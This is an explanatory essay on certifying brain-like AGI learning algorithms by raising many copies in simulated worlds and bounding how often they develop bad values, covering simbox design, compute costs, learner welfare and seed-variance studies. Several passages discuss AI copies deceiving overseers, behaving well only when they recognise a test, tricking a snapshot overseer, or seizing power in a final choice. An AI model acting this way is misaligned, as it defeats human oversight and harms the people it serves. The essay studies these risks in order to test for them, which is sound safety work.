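# Certifying a learning algorithm by running many simulated upbringings

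## What would be certified and why the algorithm is the thing to test

Certification by simulated upbringing is a proposed way to test a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, one that would learn roughly as an animal does. It would start with almost no knowledge and a small set of built-in likes and dislikes, then pick up its beliefs, habits and goals over something like a lifetime. Testers would let many copies grow up in many different simulated worlds, judge the goals each one had developed, and use the number of bad results to calculate an upper limit on how often the design goes wrong.

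The algorithm is the thing to test because all copies share its code and keep it as they learn. The more obvious plan is to raise one copy, examine it closely and release it if it seems decent. But that copy may not stay decent if it keeps learning after the examination, and a second copy with the same code may never have been decent at all.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

The proposal rests on a theory of the brain that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, set out in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022 that he has since revised several times. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of things human intelligence can do.) His essay *Two subsystems* divides the brain in two and assigns more than 90% of it, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, to the Learning Subsystem.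 Evolution supplied this subsystem's learning rules and general wiring plan, but its contents start out random, so its first outputs, such as a twitch, are useless. Experience then adjusts billions or trillions of parameters, probably the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the outputs become useful to the animal.

The Steering Subsystem is the remaining tenth or less of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits directly. One circuit makes a mouse run when a dark shape, which is often a bird, expands overhead. Others send training signals, especially reward, to the learning part of the brain. Byrnes points out that humans and squirrels both have a cortex that runs a broadly similar learning algorithm, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts and the human learns to seek social standing because their brainstems reward different things.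 He admits this is oversimplified.

Byrnes calls the built-in sources of reward innate drives and distinguishes them from the goals that an adult pursues. For example, no circuit in the hypothalamus represents debt, so the learning part has to build that concept from experience before a person can want to get out of debt. That wish develops through a long interaction between the fixed drives and whatever the person has learned, and Byrnes doesn't expect individual drives to match neatly with the values that people have words for. Much of the case for certification follows from this, because someone could read every line of code for the drives and still not know what a given copy would end up wanting.

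*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* presents Byrnes's claim that the cortex starts empty as a hypothesis, and many researchers reject it. His 2026 update, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, because they think evolution put ready-made modules into the cortex. He counts Randall O'Reilly and others who model the brain as a network of simple learning units as more sympathetic, and a neuroscientist's essay in Asterisk, *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, calls his synthesis remarkable. The disagreement matters less for certification than it might seem, because an engineer who builds an AI on this plan makes the learning part start empty, whether or not the human cortex does. It does affect how much human childhoods can teach us about artificial ones.

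Such an AI would run what Byrnes calls a yet-to-be-invented variation on model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, and changes itself to get more of it. "Model-based" means that the program also learns to predict its surroundings and picks plans by their predicted results. The source code has a slot where programmers can put any reward function, the rule that turns events into reward. Some drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for the learner to become intelligent at all. Human social instincts (sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness) are not, and Byrnes expects to find them in an AGI only if someone works out how they function and persuades developers to include them. By default, he expects whatever other drives programmers think of, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Leaving the slot empty wouldn't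 help, because a learner without drives has no values to certify. Byrnes points out that if the reward is always zero, the game-playing program MuZero will produce random outputs forever.

### Why a test of a trained copy expires

Today's language models mostly stop learning after training, when their developers freeze the weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) traces this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new learning to damage old skills. Because the weights are frozen, a model that is tested for safety today will have the same weights a year later.

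A brain has no such freeze. Suppose a brain-like AGI believes that demand falls when prices rise, then reads that many studies find no job losses from a minimum wage. It works out a subtler view that reconciles the two and builds on that. In Byrnes's account, this process is the same in the laboratory and long after release. He considers this both a strength of the design and a serious hazard. He compares the situation to that of a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to serve the country and would like to guarantee their own future conduct. The president can give an honest accountant all the bank passwords, but has no equally simple way to control what they will want later.

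Existing systems already have a mild version of this problem. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployed agent whose performance changed without a recorded release, so the release history could not show whether old evaluations still held. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) calls this evidence decay and attributes it to accumulating memory, altered tools and changes in the environment. Both papers are mostly about performance rather than goals, so they show only that test results can become outdated even without a learner whose motives change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) is more relevant here. A robot that improves itself partly decides which experiences it will have next, and the survey cites research in which an agent's own updates can make it less safe. It recommends evaluating the process of change instead of a single saved state.

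Byrnes doubts that repeatedly retesting the AGI would work for long. Even if careful study can make sense of one entry in its learned model of the world, there are millions of entries, they keep changing, and a firm that keeps pausing its AGI to inspect them will lose to a firm that does not. He also considers running an old snapshot of the AGI and giving it a veto over the later version. But the later version might trick the snapshot, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back.

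Freezing the copy after its upbringing would restore the value of the test, and for some uses that may be the right choice. But it would be a serious limitation. Byrnes likens a person without continual learning to a patient with complete anterograde amnesia, who can form no new memories. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that an agent should never stop searching for better behaviour if it still receives a signal of its own performance after release. Certification is for developers who choose to let the copy keep learning.

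Copies of the same learner can also turn out differently. Two learners with the same code begin with different random parameters and meet different events. Each acts on what it has learned so far, so a small early difference changes what it experiences next. Byrnes notes that people who grow up in very different cultures come to hold systematically different ideas of a good life, but only experiments can show how widely artificial learners would vary. He expects companies to clone one well-behaved adult, since raising each copy would cost far more. This doesn't remove the problem, because the clones start out identical but then each learns from a different job.

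### A machine that turns upbringings into values

The alternative is to treat the learning algorithm and its innate drives as one machine and to certify the machine. Its input is an upbringing, meaning everything a copy experiences from its first moment until someone judges it. Chance also enters, through the random starting parameters and through any random choices the learner makes while exploring. The output is a learner with some set of values:

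V = F(u, r)

Here u is the upbringing, r is chance, and V is the resulting set of values. The algorithm, the drives and the size of the learner together determine F. A developmental run is one pass through F, from initial state to verdict. F stays the same while every V keeps changing, so evidence about F could stay valid longer than evidence about any particular V.

Testers next need a set B of unacceptable values, which they define before the first run. A run that ends in B is a bad value outcome. They also need an upbringing distribution D, a stated probability distribution from which they draw the simulated upbringings. For any single upbringing u, let q(u) be the chance that a copy raised that way turns out badly. The failure rate p is the average of q(u) over the distribution:

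p = P(F(u, r) ∈ B), with u drawn from D
 = the mean of q(u) over D

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Say 99% of the upbringings in D are ordinary, and a copy raised in one of them turns out badly 1 time in 10,000. The other 1% leave the copy isolated from all company, and 1 in 5 of those copies turns out badly. Then

p = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0021

or about 1 in 480, and the isolated upbringings account for some 95% of it. Now raise their share from 1% to 10%. The failure rate becomes about 1 in 50, although nobody has touched the machine. A car's accident rate depends on the roads in the same way. So p belongs to the machine and the distribution jointly, and there is no such thing as the failure rate of an algorithm by itself.

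The scheme assumes that F does not change. But a copy might rewrite its own drives, and Byrnes expects AGIs to have more options for permanent self-modification than people have, because code is easier to alter than brains. Testers could let copies do this inside the simulation and count the results as part of the run. Otherwise, the certificate has to lapse as soon as a copy edits its drives.

### What the certificate would have to contain

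A complete certificate might read like this:

> When version 4.1 of the learning algorithm, with drive set 12 and 100 billion adjustable parameters, grows up in worlds drawn from upbringing distribution D, after 20 simulated years it is willing to deceive its overseers for its own advantage in at most 1 run in 1,000 (95% confidence).

The certificate has to specify eight things: the version of the algorithm, the drives, the scale, the distribution of upbringings, the time horizon, the definition of "bad", the bound and the confidence. If any one is missing, the rest mean little.

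If the certificate omits the version number, the developer can change the learning rate, release the result as 4.2 and claim that the same certificate covers it. David Jilk's *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) identifies a similar weakness in mathematical proofs of safe behaviour, which are extremely arduous to produce and must be redone for every revision of an agent's software. A statistical test must also be repeated after each revision, but this takes more computing time than ingenuity.

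If the certificate does not specify the drive set, it covers machines with opposite temperaments. Byrnes thinks the human circuits for compassion and spite are separable, so the same learning algorithm could come with strong compassion or strong spite. If the certificate does not specify the scale, the testers may have raised small, cheap learners and sold a large one. Byrnes asks whether an AGI with ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold would have systematically different motivations, and says he does not know.

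The isolated upbringings described above show why the distribution matters. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues more generally that we can't assume evidence from one distribution holds under another, and that deployed AI usually faces a shift in distribution.

The 20 years are just as necessary. Jacob Cannell proposes tests of this general kind in his 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He expects altruism scores to fluctuate as an agent develops, since even very altruistic adults may once have been selfish children. An agent could also become more selfish over time. A test that ended after one simulated week would miss either change, and a 20-year test would still miss any change that came later.

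Without a definition of bad, the testers can decide afterwards that a copy that lied to its overseers was showing initiative. Without a bound on the failure rate, "rarely" might mean one run in a million or one in ten. The bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observed runs at a given confidence level. If that level is missing, a reader can't tell how strongly the runs support the bound, which could be based on three runs or three thousand.

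Even with all eight items in place, the certificate describes a population of runs, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether their own copy came from a bad run.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2017 Jilk and colleagues considered AGI that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. They argued that for this kind of AI, unlike others, it is appropriate to reason about safety as one would about people. They suggested that basic drives that promote social interaction might be essential to its intelligence and might also help make it friendly to humans. They proposed installing such drives and then raising the AGI in something like a loving family. In a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, Jilk still calls for an AGI "educated and reared much like a human child". This plan describes one good upbringing and doesn't estimate what the same machine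 would become after a poor one.

The idea of using many simulated worlds comes from Cannell, who would raise small societies of agents in sealed simulations he calls simboxes. The agents would not know that anyone was watching, and human judges would score how far each one acts for the good of others. Cannell wants the scores mainly to guide improvements to the design from one round to the next, whereas certification would use similar runs to bound a failure rate. He also disagrees with Byrnes about what most shapes an agent's behavior. Cannell thinks intelligent systems largely converge on the same basic objectives, so they differ mainly because of their training environments, while Byrnes thinks the choice of reward function matters by far the most. The definition of p holds under either view, but after a bad test result Cannell's view would lead a developer to revise the upbringing, and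 Byrnes's would lead them to revise the drives.

Byrnes contributed the shift from goals to drives. On what he calls the controlled path, designers decide what the AGI should want and try to make it want that. On the social-instinct path, they do not know its specific goals, and they base their confidence on the drives that produced those goals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which summarises the plan for neuroscientists, describes it as reverse-engineering the human drives behind social and moral intuitions, editing them and installing them in AGIs. According to the same summary, the plan works with drives because the learning part of an adult brain is far too complex to understand directly.

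But knowing the drives is not enough without knowing how they combine with experience, and Byrnes says the textbook on that subject hasn't been written yet. Simulated upbringings would let testers count outcomes without waiting for it. Byrnes doubts that sandbox tests would be enough on their own. No one has ever certified a learning algorithm this way, so the question remains open in practice.

The reference test is an imaginary result for trying out the method. It consists of 3,000 developmental runs, each with its own upbringing drawn from the stated distribution, and the judges call none of the runs bad. This is roughly the result a developer would want before signing a certificate like the one above.

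## Building the simulated upbringings and what they would cost

Each developmental run begins when the testers sample an upbringing, start the simulated world and leave a new copy of the learning algorithm to grow up in it for 20 or 30 simulated years. The copy learns to see, move and use a language. It may or may not make friends, and it ends up with more or less power over those around it. It then faces a situation that reveals its goals, and the judges decide whether it turned out badly.

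Nobody has built such a world for a brain-like learner. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* has the most detailed plan, but parts of it need to change before it can be used for certification.

### From a text game to a full world

Cannell's simplest simbox is a text role-playing game run by a language model. An agent types what it does or says, and the model describes what the agent then perceives. More complex simboxes are worlds like Minecraft, a game of building and survival, and the most complex are as rich as the world of *The Matrix*, though usually with a fantasy setting. The software would simulate in detail only what some agent is looking at and approximate the rest, so the cost would depend mostly on the number of agents and hardly at all on the size of the world.

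He thinks the exact physics matters little, because an intelligent agent learns whatever physics it grows up with. That may be right for intelligence, but it's less convincing for innate drives. He notes that human babies are born with a face detector that is hardly more than a smiley-face detector, and he thinks it helps the brain find and connect to the much better concept of a face that it learns later. This matching has to happen in an early window, and it can go wrong if early life is too unlike what evolution prepared the brain for. A text game has no faces, so if the drives include sympathy triggered by a crying face, that drive never fires and the copy grows up as if it lacked the drive. Text worlds are therefore good for debugging the test, but the runs used for certification need a world that contains the cues the drives depend on.

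Some of the parts already existed in 2025. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced that August, generates a world from a text description and lets a user explore it in real time. At its release it could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, and it did poorly with several independent characters in one place. A 20-year upbringing requires a world where a house is still there a decade later. Ordinary game engines can do this easily because they store the position of every wall. Simulated characters were further along. Early in 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University simulated the social lives of more than 10,000 characters driven by language models. A near-term simbox would probably put characters like these into a conventional game engine. But language models are trained on text from the internet, so a medieval blacksmith might mention software, which would undermine the next part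 of the design.

### Keeping out computers and gods

Cannell's agents are born in the simulation and usually die in it, and they have no word for computation or simulation. He argues that such an agent would be even less likely than we are to work out that its world is artificial. He suggests that John von Neumann, raised in a village in 400 BCE, would at best have become a philosopher like Plato, and more likely a farmer. The agents' ignorance helps contain them. It also makes their behaviour better evidence, since a learner that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

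The drawback is that the agents can't learn from the internet, where language models get most of their knowledge. Human authors, with help from language models, would instead write the simulated world's history and its books. Cannell argues that testers wouldn't have to re-create the whole history that produced the internet's knowledge, because a brain-like learner needs only one lifetime of experience, and people became intelligent long before anyone wrote an encyclopedia. This approach requires a learner that needs as little data as a child, so it would not work for GPT-3, the 2020 language model, which by his estimate needed the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience.

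A world without computers still has to give the agents something like technology, because testers need to see what a learner does once it can invent things and gain power from them. Cannell uses magic for this. A magic system is a hard puzzle that agents have practical reasons to solve, and its designers can compress centuries of invention into a few years. One spell might stand in for nuclear weapons and another, which raises the dead, for uploading minds to computers. But if the magic is rich enough to stand in for programming, it starts to give agents clues about what their world is made of. If it's too simple, the learner may be less ambitious inside the simbox than it would be outside, and the test result will be too favorable.

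Cannell worries more about religion than about escape. If an agent believes that a god will reward it for kindness after death, it has a selfish reason to be kind, and its judges can't tell whether it cares about anyone else. They could look inside its mind at every important decision, but he expects this to cost too much. So he wants worlds whose belief systems don't include gods who judge altruism. An afterlife is fine if everyone gets the same one. Failing that, the gods could judge people on something irrelevant to altruism, as in the Aztec religion, which reserved a paradise for people who drowned or were killed by lightning.

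Keeping simulated agents from believing in a judging god is hard, because they may invent one for themselves. Cannell concedes that human societies have done so repeatedly, though he takes some comfort from Confucianism and the Greek philosophers. He also suggests that human-controlled characters might guide the first agents by "divine intervention", which seems likely to encourage religious belief. A real copy will also meet people who believe in divine judgement and may come to believe in it too. If the distribution of simulated upbringings excludes such beliefs, the tests provide no evidence about copies that hold them.

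### The closing choice

Cannell's worlds end with one agent acquiring decisive magical power. The winner can give up its own life to resurrect all the others and empower them permanently, or it can rule the world forever to their detriment. He intends this to represent the choice a very powerful AI might one day have about us.

Finding the magic is a good final test, but a poor way to count failures, because only the winner takes it. If 20 learners grow up in one world and the most ruthless tends to win, the test measures the goals of ruthless winners, although the certificate is supposed to cover every copy. If the winner is usually the learner with the most friends, the bias runs the other way. Testers could avoid this bias by saving the simulation's state shortly before the end and running a separate ending for each learner, in which that learner finds the magic. This adds little to the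 cost, since only the last few days run more than once.

The choice also has to match the definition of a bad value outcome. If the certificate is about deceiving overseers, the learner needs an overseer, perhaps a guild master who gives it orders and can't check that it carried out every one. Testing the learner's loyalty to its village wouldn't be enough, because a copy that would die for its village might still lie to the guild master.

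Another part of Cannell's plan would distort the statistics. To save computing power, he would have software manage many worlds at once, branching the useful ones, merging those that become alike and shutting down any in which the agents learn little. That makes sense when searching for a good design, but certification has to count every upbringing the testers draw. In the invented numbers from earlier, 1% of upbringings are isolated and cause about 95% of the failures. Isolated copies probably learn slowly. If the software shuts down their worlds and the testers leave them out, the measured failure rate drops from about 1 in 480 to 1 in 10,000, even though the learning algorithm is unchanged.

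### Specifying the distribution

An upbringing distribution is, in practice, a program that makes random choices. It might give a copy two attentive caregivers with probability 0.7, one overworked caregiver with probability 0.2, and so on. Then it picks the food supply, the local culture and the number of other children nearby. These choices have to depend on each other where the real factors do. For example, a famine should make it more likely that a caregiver dies.

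The testers can't directly control some factors. A copy's peers and power depend partly on what it does, since a friendly copy makes friends and a clever one finds magic early. The program can set only the starting conditions and the rules, such as how many rivals live in the village and how well hidden the spell book is. Chance also affects the upbringing, through the weather, illness and the copy's own random exploration.

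For human children, the probabilities can come from surveys of income and neglect, but there is no population of artificial learners to survey. The best available starting point is the developer's own plan for raising real copies, plus everything that might go wrong with it. The program also has to cover adulthood, because a run that ends at 18, with the learner still under supervision, would miss the most important years. Byrnes compares programmers to parents whose children behave well at home, then spend years in a distant city and settle into whatever habits suit them there. As a first approximation, he would mostly ignore the childhood of an AGI that has been in the real world for a long time, though he adds that an AGI may do something irreversible before the effects of its childhood have worn off.

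A single simulated village may be enough to show that a learner exploits its neighbours, but the testers need at least a second village to find out how it treats strangers or people its neighbours despise.

Suppose the testers settle on ten factors with five equally likely settings each. That is a crude description of a childhood, yet it allows 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. With 3,000 independent draws, they would see the following:

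| Factors considered together | Possible combinations of settings | Average runs per combination | Share that never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 600 | about 0% |
| 2 | 1,125 | 120 | about 0% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 24 | about 0% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 4.8 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 787,500 | 0.96 | 38% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0003 | 99.97% |

So 3,000 runs cover each individual factor very well but include almost none of the possible complete upbringings. If a copy turns bad only when five particular settings coincide, the test may well contain no such case. Unequal probabilities make this worse. If isolation and great power each occur independently in 1% of upbringings, the expected number of copies with both is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that the test contains none.

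Random sampling can still give a valid bound on p without covering every combination. A very rare combination contributes almost nothing to the average, provided the distribution gives it the right weight. Missed combinations become dangerous when the weights are wrong, for example when a developer raises far more isolated, powerful copies than the program assumed.

Software testers address missing combinations with a covering array, a compact list of cases in which every pair (or every triple) of settings appears at least once. Testers of upbringings could use one to look for bad combinations, but they would be choosing the cases on purpose, so they couldn't calculate p as if the cases were random draws. A milder remedy is to fix the number of runs at each setting of a factor in proportion to its probability and draw everything else at random. This keeps the average unbiased and prevents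 a setting such as famine from being left out by chance.

### The computing bill

Cannell estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so one life takes about 10²⁵ operations. The 3,000 lives of the reference test take 3 × 10²⁸ operations. A developer might want a bound a thousand times lower, which would require three million lives and 3 × 10³¹ operations.

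The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. That is as much computation as 50 simulated lives, so the reference test equals 60 such runs. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. If that trend has held, the largest run in late 2026 is about ten times bigger, and the reference test equals roughly six runs of that size.

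One can also compare the test with all the AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the chips running at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a worldwide total of about 42 million by late 2026. One H100 can do 1,979 trillion simple operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The table assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed and run only the test.

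| Test | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Total operations | All AI chips, late 2026 | OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 lives | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 11 days | 8½ months |
| 3,000 lives | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1 day | 26 days |
| 3 million lives | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10³¹ | 29 years | 700 years |
| 3 million lives | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 years | 70 years |

The lower brain estimate comes from *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, which discusses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She assumed 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the median in a report by Joe Carlsmith, which gives 10²⁴ operations per lifetime. She gave only 5% weight to the possibility that a transformative AI could be trained with about one human lifetime of computing, so the computing needed could also be much higher than either estimate.

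A single data centre would be slow. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. That training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for two simulated lives, so the site could raise nearly 50 copies a month. Lee expected Colossus 2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists as the world's largest AI data centre, to more than double that rate by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 would then need up to two and a half years to run the reference test.

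At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, one life costs about $7 million and the reference test about $21 billion. That is an enormous sum for a safety test, but it is about what one leading company spends on computing in half a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Three million lives would cost $21 trillion, which no company could pay.

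Cannell's argument that testing would cost far less is fair for research but doesn't help with certification. He says a developer who needs N training runs to arrive at a good design can do them all in simboxes and then train the final version once in the real world, for a total of N + 1. Those N runs are spread over many versions of the algorithm, but a certificate covers only one, so the 3,000 certification runs can't start until the design is finished.

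Smaller learners would need far less computation. The sample certificate described a learner with 100 billion adjustable parameters, a thousandth of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If the computation falls in proportion, the whole reference test takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, not much more than training GPT-4 took. The first affordable certificates would probably be for learners of this size, and they wouldn't be valid for any other size.

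### How long a run takes and whether people can join in

Extra chips let testers raise more copies at once, but they don't necessarily make any one copy grow up faster. Byrnes is optimistic about speed because silicon chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers are 10,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work over many parts, they could still run a brain a thousand times faster than real time, fitting twenty years of experience into about a week. He warns that the true speedup could be much lower or higher. At a thousandfold speedup, each copy would occupy more than 12,000 H100s, and a fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 could raise about 135 copies at a time.

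Cannell thinks memory will probably keep brain-sized learners from running much faster than real time on chips like today's. By his estimate, the connections of one brain fill about 10 terabytes even after heavy compression. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so each learner needs about 125 chips to store its connections, and those chips spend much of their time fetching data. If he is right, a 20-year upbringing takes about 20 years, no matter how much the developer spends.

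His own solution is to let many agents share most of their memory and learn from each other's experience. A hundred of them, each in its own world, could learn almost 100 times faster than one. But certification needs copies that grow up separately. The hundred agents produce a single mind, so they count as one run, and that mind had an upbringing unlike that of any copy raised alone.

Speed also affects whether real people can take part. A learner running a thousand times faster than a human lives through six weeks during a one-hour conversation, so the testers have to slow it down every time it talks to someone. Byrnes considers an upbringing with thousands of hours of human company. At 5,000 hours, the conversations would take seven months around the clock, in a run that otherwise lasts a week. The reference test would need 15 million hours of human time, or about 7,500 people working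 full-time for a year.

If the simulated upbringings include no real people, nobody would find out whether a copy exploits real people's weaknesses. Simulated characters may forgive too easily or never notice flattery, and a copy that grows up among them will adapt to them. This matters a great deal if the overseers it must not deceive are human.

Byrnes suggests having learners watch people instead of talking with them, since recordings can play at any speed. He thinks children learn social behaviour mostly by watching, and that explicit teaching is rare in most cultures. So an AGI might get most of its upbringing from YouTube. But many YouTube videos show phones and computers, which Cannell's agents must never see. Combining the two proposals would require filming thousands of hours of ordinary life in a period setting. Recordings also can't react when the learner lies.

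A workable compromise might be to use simulated characters as company in nearly all runs and real people in a small random sample. Thirty runs with 5,000 hours of human company each would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 full-time years. A large difference between the two groups would show that the simulated characters are a poor substitute, but thirty runs are too few to reveal a small difference.

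### What the testers would owe the learners

Testers have to neglect some copies to learn what neglect does to them. If 1% of the upbringings are isolated, the reference test includes 30 copies that each spend up to 30 years without company. A test of three million upbringings would include 30,000 such copies, with up to 900,000 years of isolation in total. Oversampling harsh upbringings to reduce the number of runs would raise the share of isolated copies.

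Whether this is cruel depends on whether the learners can suffer. Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious, even if their designers try to avoid it. Cannell calls them our "mind children" and suggests that testers might avoid or fake some of the pain. He thinks any agent with preferences has states it would rather not be in, but human and animal suffering goes beyond this. He cites suicide as evidence, since an agent that sought only to increase its own power would never choose it.

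But pain is part of the drive set. If the product will feel pain when others reject it and the test copies don't, the testers have certified a different machine. Stopping a run once the copy seems miserable doesn't work either, because the testers most need to know how those lives turn out. A developer could leave the cruellest upbringings out of the distribution. That may well be the decent choice, but the developer would then have to state on the certificate that it doesn't cover copies raised that way.

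Cannell's main concession to the learners is to archive every agent of moral worth at the end of its run, so that a richer and safer civilisation could revive it later. At his 2022 prices, storing one 10-terabyte mind costs about $100 a year, or $300,000 a year for the reference test. He expects that the electricity to run a revived mind will eventually cost about $10 a year. These costs are tiny next to the $21 billion test, so it would be hard to justify not archiving the learners.

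Still, a promise of revival does not make the first life less lonely, and none of the learners agreed to this. A copy that passes and enters the real world will also discover that its childhood was staged and that its makers shut down its friends, which could make it harder for the copy to trust them. Cannell himself says that nobody wants to give resources to a completely unaligned mind, so the copies that turned out badly would have the least chance of leaving the archive. These would often be the copies that the testers had treated worst.

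## How much copies of one learner differ when raised separately

Before running 3,000 simulated lives, a developer would want to know how much the copies are likely to differ. If copies with the same drives nearly always end up with the same goals, testers will learn most of what they can from the first few dozen, but if the goals vary widely, even a few hundred copies may not reliably predict the next one.

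Nobody has raised a brain-like learner, so the evidence is indirect. When researchers retrain a neural network with a new random seed, they change the chance element r in V = F(u, r) and keep the upbringing u almost the same. Biologists can do nearly the same with cloned animals. Twin and adoption studies include real differences in upbringing, but they follow people whose innate drives also differ.

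### Fifty language models from five recipes

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. For a language model, it determines the initial parameters and the order in which the model reads its training text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, nearly all the copies reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

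Copies with the same score often gave different answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. Kappa is 1 when two copies always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. If two copies each use four answer options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they choose the same answer about five times in eight.

Two of the 50 runs went wrong. Their training error spiked and their accuracy dropped well below that of the other copies. Both had 410 million parameters, so 2 of the 10 runs at the largest size failed and none of the 40 smaller ones did. This is weak evidence that size matters, because two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would land in the same size group 18% of the time. The parameters of both runs had started to change in an unusual way long before accuracy suffered, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the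 143,000 training steps to make a reliable prediction. Stopping a bad run then would save at most about a sixth of the training steps.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds even more regularity inside the network, where four copies with different seeds have the same large-scale layout. If brain-like learners are similar, the copies in a simbox will probably all learn to see, walk and talk in much the same way. They may still differ in the particular choices on which the judges base their verdict.

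### Alike on the test, different outside it

An older experiment shows that copies with equal scores can still differ greatly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained model. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the starting values of a small final component and in the random batches of training examples.

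Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but many copies answered that it did. On a broader set of such sentences, some copies used the grammar and did fairly well, while others mostly ignored word order and did badly.

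In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call training underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

The usual test of a copy's values is ordinary life in the village. Every copy might keep its promises there for 20 simulated years, some because they care about others and some because liars lose customers. The two kinds would behave differently only when a lie is safe, for example when the guild master can't check the work. McCoy and colleagues suspect that networks differ in this way because they start with few built-in preferences among solutions, and that stronger built-in biases might reduce the variation. Innate drives are biases of roughly this kind, so a well-chosen set might make copies more alike than the 100 BERTs were, but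 no one has tested this.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with different seeds learn to reach goals in a small environment. Two of them succeeded 36% and 37% of the time over all of training, and both reached 48% near the end. In the final evaluation, one succeeded 64% of the time and the other 39%.

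Some of the apparent differences between copies arise because the test has a limited number of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT model 1,000 times each. The standard deviation of the copies' error rates was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After a correction for the limited number of questions, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. So more than 90% of the smaller model's apparent variance was noise, while most of the larger model's was real, and the larger model's true variance was about 100 times as great. A developer who had studied only the smaller model would have greatly underestimated how much copies of the larger one differ.

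Testers can also measure this noise by testing one copy twice. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) does this with robot arms. Four seeds of a control program called ACT differed no more than chance would explain, but seeds of another program, SmolVLA, differed by more than that, mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. In a simbox, testers could replay the final choice several times from one saved state. If the same copy resurrects its friends in half the replays and enslaves them in the other half, the judges have a problem that running more upbringings won't solve.

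### When learners chase rewards

Reinforcement learners resemble a brain-like learner more closely than language models trained only to imitate text do, because a reinforcement learner's actions partly determine what it experiences next.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 copies of each of several agents, in one case on a simulated gene-therapy task. One simple agent had no record of whether an earlier, necessary event had happened. Its copies split into a tight cluster with poor scores and a wide spread of better ones, which an average over all 50 would have hidden. Sixteen of the 50 brought about the necessary event at most 15% of the time. Giving the same kind of agent the missing information was a small design change, but it removed the split, and the copies finished close together near the top.

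Variation between copies is therefore something a designer can influence. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce it on purpose. They define an algorithm's inconsistency as

inconsistency = the average of D(π₁, π₂) over pairs of copies and typical situations

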